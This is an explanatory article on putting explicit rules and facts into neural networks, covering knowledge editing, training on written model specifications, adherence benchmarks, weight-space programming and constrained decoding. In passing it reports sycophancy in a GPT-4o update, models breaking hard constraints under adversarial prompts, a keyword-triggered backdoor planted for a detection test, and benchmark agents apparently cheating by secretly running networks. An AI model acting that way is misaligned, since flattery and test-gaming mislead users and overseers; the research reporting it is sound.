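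Wang and colleagues left out rules that were long, had many conditions or depended on special assumptions. Most laws have at least one of these features. A separate benchmark, also called *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025), includes legal, medical and historical rules. One rule prescribes a six-month license suspension and a $1,000 fine for drivers whose breath alcohol is between two limits. The model then has to give the penalty for a driver with a particular reading, which means checking whether the reading is between those limits.

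Llama-2-7B was edited with a mixture of rules, and each edit was left in place. After 100 edits, GRACE, which stores edits in a lookup table inside the network, scored 94.0 out of 100 for stating the rules but only 2.2 for applying them to cases. A question about a particular case, such as one driver, produces a vector too far from the one stored for the rule, so the edit does not apply.

After three edits on the mixed set, ROME scored 85.9 for stating the rules and 95.3 for applying them, though three edits are too few for a reliable estimate. After 100 edits, both scores had fallen to about 6. On the legal rules alone, ROME scored below 13 on both measures from the beginning. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, not the percentage of correct answers.

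Zhou and colleagues' own method, RTE, does not change the model's weights. It compresses each rule into a set of vectors, and for each question a small network combines the relevant ones and places the result in front of the question. After 100 edits, RTE scored about 44 both for stating and for applying the rules. When the researchers left out the added vectors after the full set of edits, its average score fell from 38.7 to 4.6. The model itself had therefore learned almost nothing, and the rules were in effect stored outside it.

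Editing a definition causes similar trouble, since a definition is also a general statement. Changing what counts as a publisher, for example, changes which companies are publishers. Niu, Peng and colleagues report in *RelEdit* that existing methods can have difficulty with related concepts after a definition changes.

One way around the problem is to keep the rule outside the model and write only its results into the weights. *ChainEdit* (2025) extracts logical rules from a database of facts, applies them to each new fact, and enters the derived facts in the same batch. For Northtown, it would enter both the new mayor and the new council chair. The method raised MEMIT's score for logical generalization on RippleEdits from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. However, a program outside the network does the reasoning, so someone must run it again to add the council chair of a town founded later.

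### A rule as a penalty in training

Developers who want a model to follow a rule in general usually train it on many cases instead of calculating a change to its weights. The idea is older than today's chatbots. The conventional way is to add a second penalty to the one that training already minimizes:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{rule}}$$

The first term measures how badly the network performs its task, and the second measures how badly it breaks the rule. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the second term.

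*Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo and Arik, 2022) describes an experiment at Google in which a small network predicted the motion of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. The rule was the conservation of energy. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of predictions that obeyed the rule from 0.7 to 0.9, but did not make the predictions more accurate. Higher values brought the share closer to 1 and made the predictions less accurate.

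The DeepCTRL method trains a network with varying rule strengths, so a user can adjust the strength later without retraining. It also works for rules that have no convenient formula for a gradient. For the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease, DeepCTRL slightly changes a patient's blood pressure reading and checks whether the predicted risk moves in the same direction.

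In one group of patients, most cases contradicted this rule, and the network's error rose steadily as the rule became stronger. Training therefore encodes a badly chosen rule in the weights as readily as a good one, and even a true rule is only one of several training goals.

### Training on written specifications

Companies that develop chatbots now write down how their models should behave and use the document in training. OpenAI's document is the Model Spec, which had about 28,000 words in the summer of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists three uses for it:

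- People who rate answers use it as a guide. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that highly rated answers become more likely.
- In a method called deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains its reasoning models to consult the rules and reason about them before they answer.
- OpenAI uses test prompts based on the document to measure how well its models follow it.

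Anthropic calls its document of written principles a constitution. In a method the company published in 2022, a model uses such principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers. A model also uses them to compare pairs of answers, which replaces much of the work of human raters. The current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), describes the goal as a model that is like a person who has good values and is also very good at their job. That goal is harder to turn into a yes-or-no test than a rule about who chairs a council.

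Both documents also contain firmer statements. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a post for the research organization GovAI, gives the example of the Model Spec's absolute ban on sexual content involving minors. Another is the constitution's instruction to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. A programmer couldn't write either as a simple condition, because someone first has to judge whether a particular text or action falls under it.

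In all these methods, the document affects the weights only through examples, ratings and comparisons. Nobody translates its sentences into particular weights. A developer who changes a sentence must therefore produce new training material, train the model again, and test it to find out what effect the change had.

Other goals can also override the document. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, although the Model Spec prohibited this. According to *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals. This is the same problem as choosing $\lambda$ for the pendulum, but with many more goals to balance.

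### Measured adherence

Knowing what a document prescribes is easier than following it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a quiz whose answers follow from a constitution. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion weights, answered 98.3 percent of the questions correctly with the constitution in its prompt, which shows that nearly all of them can be answered from the document. The paper's own models, with 3 billion weights, scored around 67 percent, but the difference in size makes this a poor comparison of training with prompting.

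Ahmed and colleagues measured behavior by writing test prompts for each statement in a developer's document and having the developer's own model judge whether its answers complied. The scores were 81.6 percent for Anthropic, 75.9 for OpenAI and 64 for Google. Anthropic's document was its 2023 constitution, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot. Google's low score may partly reflect rules that had little to do with training the newer model.

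Some low scores came from the wording of the rules. OpenAI's document required models to respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this could save the person's life. As with Northtown's charter, a person has to decide whether the rule's wording matches its intended meaning.

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which tested its models on 596 short conversations about 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer instructs the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. GPT-4o followed the Model Spec in 72 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so its top score deserves some caution. Guo and Wolfe warn that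 the absolute scores do not reflect how important each rule is or how often such situations arise. The prompts are everyday requests, with no attempts to trick the model.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested each rule with a direct request, an ordinary scenario, a borderline case and a prompt that pressured the model to break it. They classed a rule as a hard constraint if its wording contained "must", "shall" or "may not". GPT-4o violated OpenAI's hard constraints in 36 percent of the tests, while Claude Sonnet violated Anthropic's in 3 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The Claude models violated about 19 percent of OpenAI's constraints, so the two companies' rules are not equally difficult to follow.

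These numbers depend on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had two other models judge a sample of the same answers, the share of violations of each model's own hard constraints changed considerably:

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 3.7% | 7.4% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic models rank in the same order under every judge, and the OpenAI judge was the strictest with OpenAI's model. The measured failure rates are probably too high overall, for two reasons. The program that extracted the rules tended to drop their qualifications, so a model could fail a stricter rule than the one in the document. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules, which are of the kind models usually follow best, because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content.

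Newer models break fewer rules, but they still break many. On a matched set of direct and adversarial prompts, GPT-5.5 violated 31.7 percent of the Model Spec's hard constraints, compared with 41.5 percent for GPT-4o. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent model, complied with 59.2 percent of all the study's rules at every level of pressure, compared with 28.0 percent for GPT-4o. Four prompts per rule were enough to make even Claude Haiku 4.5 break about two-fifths of the rules.

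### Why training leaves room for violations

Part of the reason lies in the penalty itself. In the simplest case, a compliant answer is a single token with score $z$ and probability $p$, and training uses the same penalty as for ordinary text. The gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1 - p)$$

If the model complies with a probability of 0.9, the push toward compliance is a tenth of its maximum, and at 0.999 it is a thousandth. Training therefore presses less and less as the model improves. The softmax function also gives every token a probability above zero, so $p$ can approach 1 but never reach it. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 answers on average, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent answers is

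$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A developer can remove this source of error by having the model always pick the most probable token. The model then complies whenever the compliant token ranks first, even if its probability is only 0.6. But the compliant token has to rank first for every possible input, and training covers only a sample of them. Training also averages the penalty over all examples. If the model breaks a rule in one of 10,000 examples and incurs a penalty of 5, the average rises by only 0.0005, and a small improvement elsewhere can outweigh that.

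Models differ in how well their compliance carries over to unfamiliar inputs. In Rhodes and Singer's tests, GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 points lower on adversarial requests than on direct ones, while the two Claude models scored slightly higher on adversarial requests. Training can therefore produce behavior that holds up under some kinds of pressure that the training may not have covered.

Even a perfect test result cannot show that a model will never break a rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 88 tests of its hard constraints under the main judge, but a model that failed 3.4 percent of such tests would still pass 88 in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence, a tester would need about three million answers without a violation, and the result would hold only for prompts similar to those tested.

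## Networks whose weights are written as programs

A neural network can represent an explicit rule exactly. Training produces weights that people can't read, but a person can also set the weights by hand, and a simple rule needs only three numbers.

### A rule in three numbers

Suppose Northtown's deputy mayor may chair a council meeting only if the mayor is absent and the deputy has taken the oath of office. Let $a$ be 1 if the mayor is absent and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the deputy has taken the oath and 0 otherwise. A threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero. With two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, the unit computes

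$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a + b - 1.5 > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

| Mayor absent ($a$) | Oath taken ($b$) | $a + b - 1.5$ | Deputy may chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The table covers every possible input, so it proves that the unit follows the rule. If the council decides that either condition is enough, an editor can change the "and" to "or" by setting the bias to −0.5. Anyone who knows what the two inputs mean can predict this effect without running the network.

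Networks that learn by gradient descent usually have smooth units, because a hard threshold gives training no gradient to follow. A common smooth unit is the sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. With the numbers above, it outputs 0.62 when both conditions hold and 0.38 when only one does, instead of 1 and 0. Multiplying the weights and the bias by 100 brings the outputs within $10^{-21}$ of 1 and 0, so a smooth unit with very large weights acts almost exactly like a hard threshold.

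### Tracr and RASP

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a whole transformer that carries it out. The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), which Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describe as a language for expressing what transformers compute.

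A RASP variable has one value at every token position. Some operations compute a new value from the values at the same position, which is what an MLP layer does. Others select certain positions and average a variable over them, which is what attention does. Suppose the input is a list of council votes, and the program should report after each vote whether "yes" has a majority so far. In slightly simplified notation:

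```
is_yes   = (token == "yes")
so_far   = select(index, index, <=)
share    = aggregate(so_far, is_yes)
majority = (share > 0.5)
```

| Vote | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| share | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| majority | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The compiler translates the program in stages:

1. It works out which values each variable can take and reserves separate dimensions for each variable in the vector that passes through the layers.
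2. For `is_yes`, it writes an MLP layer that reads the token's dimensions and puts a 1 or a 0 in the dimension for `is_yes`.
3. For `share`, it writes an attention layer. The query and key matrices give equal scores to the current vote and all earlier ones, so each gets the same proportion. The value matrix copies `is_yes`, so the weighted sum is the average.
4. For `majority`, it writes another MLP layer that compares the share with 0.5.

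Two units that set negative numbers to zero are enough for the comparison:

$$\text{majority} = \text{ReLU}\big(20(s - 0.5)\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(20(s - 0.5) - 1\big)$$

Here $s$ is the share. The result is 0 when $s$ is at most 0.5 and 1 when $s$ is at least 0.55. With nine votes or fewer, the narrowest majority is five out of nine, or 0.556, so the network is always right. With eleven votes, a majority of six gives 0.91 instead of 1. Even a compiled rule may hold only for a limited range of inputs, but here whoever writes the program can calculate the range in advance and replace 20 with a larger number if the council grows.

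Each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and a change to one variable's dimensions cannot interfere with another's. If the council starts to require a two-thirds majority, the programmer replaces 0.5 in the source and recompiles. The old and new weights differ only in the last layer.

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr to help researchers test interpretability methods on compiled networks, where they already know which program the network runs. Tracr does not help with an existing model, because it does not translate trained weights back into RASP or insert a program among them. A compiled network can also only run its program, so the network that counts votes could not answer a question about the council in English.

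### A Breakout player written by a language model

Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported in November 2026 that a language model can do the translation without a compiler. Their blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, introduced the term "weight-space programming". *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), which applies the idea to steering a real tractor, defines it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly. The model follows a description in ordinary language instead of using gradient descent.

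In the best-known experiment, GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote a network that plays a small version of the video game Breakout. The player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air while it knocks out bricks. Astra received the game's rules and source code and wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply. It could not run code or test the network. The network scored 517 points, while a network of the same design trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, scored 25. Goworek and colleagues think this baseline is weak because another study reports 679 points for well-tuned PPO, although that study's setup may differ.

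Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the experiment three times, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra had memorized a Breakout network from its training data, they also made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on them, but the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 points on both.

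Only 815 of the original network's weights (4 percent) are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two of these track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column. Its weights range from 200 to 1,000, so its units act as switches, as the sigmoid did after the weights grew a hundredfold. By contrast, a network trained with PPO uses nearly all its weights, and their typical size is 0.08.

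Because the network is so sparse, it can also be turned back into a program. Goworek and colleagues gave its weights to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyze the numbers but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each finished within about six minutes. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also found the same plan in the weights, including the fact that the network ignores the bricks.

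This comes close to what a programmer expects of source code, because a developer who wants a different strategy could change a line of the Python version and have the network written again. The network may be unnecessary, though, since the Python program plays just as well and is easier to edit. When Goworek and colleagues asked models for a strategy directly in Python, every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580 and networks that scored about 31. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as high as its programs.

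### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits this approach because a few rules are enough to play it well. Nobody can state such rules for most tasks people train networks to do. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, again in one reply and without seeing any images.

| Method | Digits recognized |
|---|---|
| Weights written by Astra (average of three networks) | 49.6% |
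| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Training on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra designed detectors for strokes, bars and closed loops, then combined them into several variants of each digit. The networks recognized about three-quarters or more of the zeros and ones but only about one-fifth of the nines. Random guessing would give 10 percent, so this knowledge helped. It is difficult to describe how a nine differs from a four in every possible handwriting.

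Most of what a language model does is more like recognizing digits than playing Breakout. Developers train models because no known set of rules predicts the next word of an arbitrary text. On this evidence, writing a language model entirely as a program is unrealistic. The more useful question is whether someone can write a small, explicit part into a model that has learned everything else from text.

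### One fault and two repairs

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small trained language model with about 800 million weights. The model tended to repeat itself when it reasoned about mathematics. On MATH-500, a test of 500 difficult problems, 93 percent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit, and 7.9 percent were correct.

Astra worked in Python with access to the weights. It could use up to 50 forward passes, in which the network runs on a batch of practice problems, but it could not train the model. It traced the loops to one direction $d$ that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the running sum. In each layer, it subtracted this direction from 64 columns of the second MLP matrix:

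$$w_j' = w_j - c_j\, d$$

Here $w_j$ is a column, and $c_j$ determines how much Astra subtracted from it. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 percent of the model. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, lists the results alongside those of his own replication with Claude Opus 5.5, which also allowed up to 50 forward passes:

| Test | Before Astra's edit | After Astra's edit | Before Claude's edit | After Claude's edit |
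|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% | 6.7% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% | 11.6% | 68.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% | 22.2% | 54.2% |

Inc. Russia reports that the large improvement came mainly from answers that Qwen could now complete, not from new mathematical knowledge. The share of Qwen's MATH-500 answers that ended before the limit rose from 7 percent before Astra's edit to 67 percent after it. Before the edit, the model rarely finished an answer, so it could rarely give a right one.

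Claude achieved a similar gain by changing a different part of the model. All its edits acted at the output. It changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and it scaled the last normalization step, which sets the size of the vector before the final matrix turns it into scores. If the scaling factor is $c$, the probabilities become

$$p_i = \frac{e^{c z_i}}{\sum_j e^{c z_j}}$$

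A factor below 1 has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. In the earlier example with three tokens, a factor of 0.5 changes the probabilities from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a loop continues only as long as the model picks the top token, the chance that it lasts ten more tokens falls from about 25 percent to less than 2 percent.

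Users can normally change the temperature without editing any weights. Kundu therefore tested the scaling by itself, and Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 6.7 to between 20.9 and 22.1 percent. Scaling alone accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval. The changes to the two token scores, combined with the scaling, must explain most of the rest.

Two very different edits fixed the same symptom, so it is hard to say that either one corrected an error in the model's code. Hase and colleagues found something similar with facts, when ROME successfully edited them in layers where tracing had not located them. An improved score after an edit therefore doesn't show that the editor found the cause of the problem.

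Neither study could improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model from Google that rarely loops. In Kundu's test its score fell by 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance. The Russian technology site iXBT explains in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. Qwen seems to have been a lucky case, a capable model with one fault that blocked nearly everything it could do.

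### How much the editors understand

Takehi and colleagues described their results as preliminary and released their complete logs. According to Inc. Russia, they also cautioned that working without training still requires calculations, tests and feedback. The successful session on Qwen lasted about 20 hours.

Critics raised the same points within days, and Goworek and colleagues summarize several of them. Matthew Honnibal objected to the claim that Astra reads weights "natively", because only three of the experiments relied on raw weights alone. Every experiment with a language model also used Python. Curtis Pyke pointed out that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which would be expected if temperature explains part of it. Andreas Maier argued that writing a network amounts to compiling a program that the model has already designed. Kundu's results support Maier,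 since every small control network that Claude repaired or wrote implemented a textbook controller.

To edit a trained network deliberately, an editor must first understand it, and the evidence is weakest for that step. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks that classify images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, Claude correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs. Claude's arithmetic was still correct and it found the two groups again, but it named the classes from memory, in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Ahmed tested only one model, mostly in single runs, and did not test editing.

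Goworek and colleagues found the same limit with language models. They trained one small model to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appears, then gave Astra its weights and those of a clean model as plain text. Astra picked out the manipulated model in all 10 runs but never found the keyword, so an editor with only that result would still not know what to change.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks under stricter conditions. Its software blocks training and detects attempts to run the network in secret, so an agent cannot find an edit by unlimited trial and error. Scores range from 0 to 1 and fall if an edit damages the model's other abilities.

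| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a small network from nothing | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing a network | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Telling a possible edit from an impossible one | 0.49 | 0.26 |

GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt four of the repair tasks, which concern reasoning loops like those in Qwen. Opus scored above zero on three of them, and a smaller Claude model on one. The scores are lower bounds because any run with signs of cheating counts as zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had yet done so. Even so, the gap between writing and repairing networks is wide. A model that writes a network decides what every unit does, while a model that repairs one must work with units that training shaped for many purposes at once.

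### Rules and facts in a trained language model

Stopping a loop changes a tendency, but encoding that the deputy chairs every council, or that Omar Reyes is mayor of Northtown, means adding a rule or a fact. The closest experiments to this are in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026). Four leading models edited Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights, to carry out one of six simple tasks: naming an opposite, a capital, a past tense or a French translation, doubling a number, or adding seven to a number.

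Each editor received 16 examples and could run the model up to 50 times. The edited model then had to complete prompts of the form "Input: Japan", followed by "Output:" on a new line. Before any edit, the model mostly copied the input and was right at most 3 percent of the time. In the edits they completed, the four editors raised its average accuracy to between 88 and 93 percent. The unedited model did about as well with the 16 examples in its prompt (89 percent) or after ordinary fine-tuning on them (about 87 percent). However, the editors often added their own examples. When Skianis and Likas limited three of the editors to the 16 examples, the edited models reached between 80 and 86 percent.

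The most legible edits add a few entries to an MLP layer, and their design can be read from the weights. The editor first measures how the 16 examples shift the model's activations at the end of the prompt. This shift, the task vector $v$, is then what the new entry adds. The entry's key $k$ matches the end of an "Input/Output" prompt. If $s = k \cdot x$ is the match between the key and an incoming vector $x$, the entry adds

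$$v \cdot \frac{\alpha s \cdot \text{silu}(\alpha s)}{\alpha \cdot \text{silu}(\alpha)} \approx s^2\, v \quad \text{for } s > 0$$

The function $\text{silu}(z)$ is close to $z$ for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones, and $\alpha$ is a large constant. At a full match ($s = 1$), the entry adds exactly $v$. Squaring the match reduces the effect of partial matches. When ROME edited Northtown in the earlier example, Southtown had a match of 0.6 and received 60 percent of the change. Here it would receive 36 percent, and a town with a match of 0.1 would receive 1 percent instead of 10.

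This precision protects ordinary text, but the key matches the prompt's format rather than its task. Skianis and Likas measured the activation of the main units in the working entries. It was typically 6.1 on the task the editor wrote the entry for, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. An entry for capitals would therefore also act on a prompt that asks for an opposite, and two separately written entries rarely work together in one model. With these limits, an expert system with thousands of rules would be impossible.

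The opposite problem is that an edit can fail when the prompt is worded differently. One editor's models fell to 13 percent accuracy when the prompt was a question and answer, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still reached 89 percent. Another editor was shown four wordings and told that the score would cover all of them. It raised the average across those four from 32 to 78 percent, but the edited models scored only 21 percent on five other wordings it had not seen.

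One variant of the experiment gives the most direct evidence on rules. Google's Gemini 4 Argon received a description of the task and the test inputs, but no answers, so it had to supply them from its own knowledge. The edited models answered all these inputs correctly. Thirty further items, which the editor had never seen, showed whether an edit contained a rule or a list:

| Task | Correct on unseen items | Weights changed | Perplexity (17.3 before) |
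|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 6.7% | 387,000 | 17.8 |
| Capitals | 16.7% | 54,000 | 17.5 |
| Past tense | 86.7% | 4.4 million | 17.4 |
| English to French | 0.0% | 175,000 | 18.0 |
| Doubling a number | 100% | 9.7 million | 33.9 |
| Adding seven | 100% | 9.7 million | 752,686 |

For the two arithmetic tasks, Gemini built circuits that work digit by digit and gave the right answer for every unseen number. These circuits encode a general rule in a trained language model. The past-tense edit also uses a rule, along with a list of irregular verbs. No rule exists for opposites, capitals and translations, so Gemini stored those answers one by one.

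Editing Qwen to add seven ruined its ability to predict text. Its perplexity rose to 752,686, whereas picking tokens at random from its vocabulary of roughly 150,000 would give a perplexity of about 150,000. Edits for adding seven can do much less damage. When Gemini received only 16 inputs instead of the whole test set, its edits changed an average of 1.2 million weights and were still right on every unseen number, and perplexity rose only to an average of 22.9. Across all editors and tasks, none of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights raised perplexity by more than 5 percent, while 5 of the 14 largest did.

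Larger models gave mixed results. For a version with 7 billion weights, Gemini used the spelling of every token in the vocabulary to write rules for counting the letters in a word and finding its last letter. The edited model scored 100 percent on counting and 99 percent on last letters, compared with 86 and 69 percent with examples in the prompt. But the letter-counting edit changed about 7 billion weights, nearly the whole model. In a version with 14 billion weights, accuracy on letter counting reached only 16 percent, and the last-letter edit ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text.

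The experiment with capitals is less informative about facts, because the unedited model already named 97 percent of the capitals when its prompt contained examples. The edit mainly got the model to use information it had. None of these studies used this method to write a new or corrected fact into a trained language model, as ROME does when it changes the city a model gives for a university. In their benchmark, Marasini and colleagues assume, rather than show, that a model cannot be given knowledge it never had. Whether this method can add or correct facts is still an open question, partly because the method is so new.

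Researchers have come closer to encoding explicit rules and verified facts in networks built for the purpose. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes a model that consists entirely of a lookup table, into which a language model writes entries line by line. The paper also cites 2025 work by Dugan and colleagues, who constructed MLPs that store facts for use in transformers. In both cases, the designers chose where to store the facts, so they did not have to fit them into weights already set by training.

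When the editors finish, they match fine-tuning but do not surpass it in most of Skianis and Likas's tests, and the two conclude that the method "adds legibility, not accuracy". To check how far the legibility extends, they applied only the recognizable entries from 47 edits that contained them. In 37 cases, these entries alone kept at least 90 percent of the accuracy. In five others, different changes were responsible for the accuracy, so a person who read only the recognizable entries would have misunderstood the edit.

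### Compiling a description into an adapter

Program-as-Weights, a system from 2026, uses the word "compiler" in another sense. It is meant for functions that are easy to describe but hard to write as code, such as deciding whether a letter to Northtown's town hall is a complaint. A developer describes the function in words, and the compiler turns the description into an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a fixed language model. That model, the interpreter, then applies the function to new letters. If $S$ is the description and $x$ the input, the system computes

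$$w = \text{compiler}(S), \qquad y = \text{interpreter}(x, w)$$

Tracr's translation follows fixed rules, so a programmer can trace each weight back to a line of the source. In Program-as-Weights, the compiler is a trained network. It can produce an adapter that does not match the description, or one that handles most letters correctly and fails on others, and a developer could not tell which ones by reading the adapter's weights. A developer who rewrites the description has to compile it again and test the result on examples, as they would after any other training.

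The adapter leaves the interpreter's own weights unchanged, so a developer can remove it and get back exactly the original model. For the rule that the mayor chairs the council, one line of ordinary code would still be better than an adapter. An adapter makes more sense for sorting letters, where a hand-designed program would probably have the same trouble that Astra's networks had with handwritten digits.

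## Keeping rules and facts outside the weights

A town that wants a chatbot to name the right mayor can keep the mayor's name in a database instead of editing the model's weights. It can also put rules in the text the model receives, or in a program that restricts or checks what the model writes. People can read and edit the database, text and program much as they would an expert system. But the model still writes the answer, so the result depends on how firmly these outside parts control what it writes.

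### One step of constrained decoding

Suppose a language model fills in a form for Northtown that has a field for the mayor's name. The model learned its facts before the election. A rule requires the field to contain a name from the town's register of current staff and officials. The register lists Omar Reyes, the new mayor, and Lena Vogt, the librarian. It no longer lists Lena Ortiz, who has left.

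Constrained decoding enforces this rule token by token. In the arrangement that *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes, a program called an incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the set $A$ of tokens that may come next. The code sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p_i' = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} & \text{if } i \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

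| First token | Model's probability | Can it begin a listed name? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 |
| Omar | 0.30 | Yes | 0.33 |
| the | 0.10 | No | 0 |

If the code picks "Lena", the model gives "Ortiz" a probability of 0.99 and "Vogt" 0.01. The register rules out "Ortiz", so the probability of "Vogt" rises to 1 and the form names the librarian as mayor.

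The field will always contain a name from the register, whatever the weights are and however someone words the question, which training can't guarantee. But the rule doesn't ensure that the name is the mayor's. If an editor shortened the list of allowed names to the current mayor's, the field would always be right, but ordinary code could copy the name just as well without a model.

The code also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Outsiders therefore can't add it to a model whose owner provides only finished text.

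### How masking distorts the probabilities

The model itself would hardly ever have named Lena Vogt. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, compare masking with an ideal procedure that keeps the model's probabilities for complete answers, drops the forbidden answers and rescales once at the end. If "Reyes" always follows "Omar", the two procedures give these results:

| Complete name | Model alone | Masking at each step | Ideal procedure |
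|---|---|---|---|
| Lena Ortiz | 59.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Lena Vogt | 0.6% | 67% | 2% |
| Omar Reyes | 30% | 33% | 98% |

At the first step, the code knows only that some listed name begins with "Lena". It doesn't take into account that the model would almost certainly continue with a forbidden surname. The ideal procedure multiplies each token's probability by a second number $c$, the probability that the model would go on to complete an allowed answer without help:

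$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \propto P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \; c(w_{\leq i})$$

Here $c$ is 0.01 after "Lena" and 1 after "Omar". Masking treats every $c$ above zero as 1. Calculating $c$ exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, which is easy for two names but infeasible for a page of code.

Park and colleagues demonstrate the effect with Mixtral-8x7B, which they asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1. Without constraints, about 90 percent of its strings did. They then imposed a grammar that allows only strings of five digits and, among those starting with 0, only 00000. Under masking, the model started with 0 about half the time and then had to complete 00000. Only 30 percent of the strings now ended with a 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the distortion for a model that finds every digit equally likely. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should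 come up once in 17 times, but masking produces it half the time.

Park and colleagues reduce the distortion with an algorithm that learns from earlier attempts. After it generates "Lena Vogt", it lowers the estimate of $c$ for the next attempt, because the first attempt showed that "Lena" rarely leads to a listed name. The estimates approach the ideal, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the algorithm can take thousands of samples to start converging.

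### Effects on the quality of answers

Several papers found that models give worse answers under constrained decoding. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the masking is usually not to blame. They prove that it can't make a correct answer $Y^*$ less likely, provided that the constraint permits this answer and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, then

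$$P_{\text{masked}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq P(Y^*)$$

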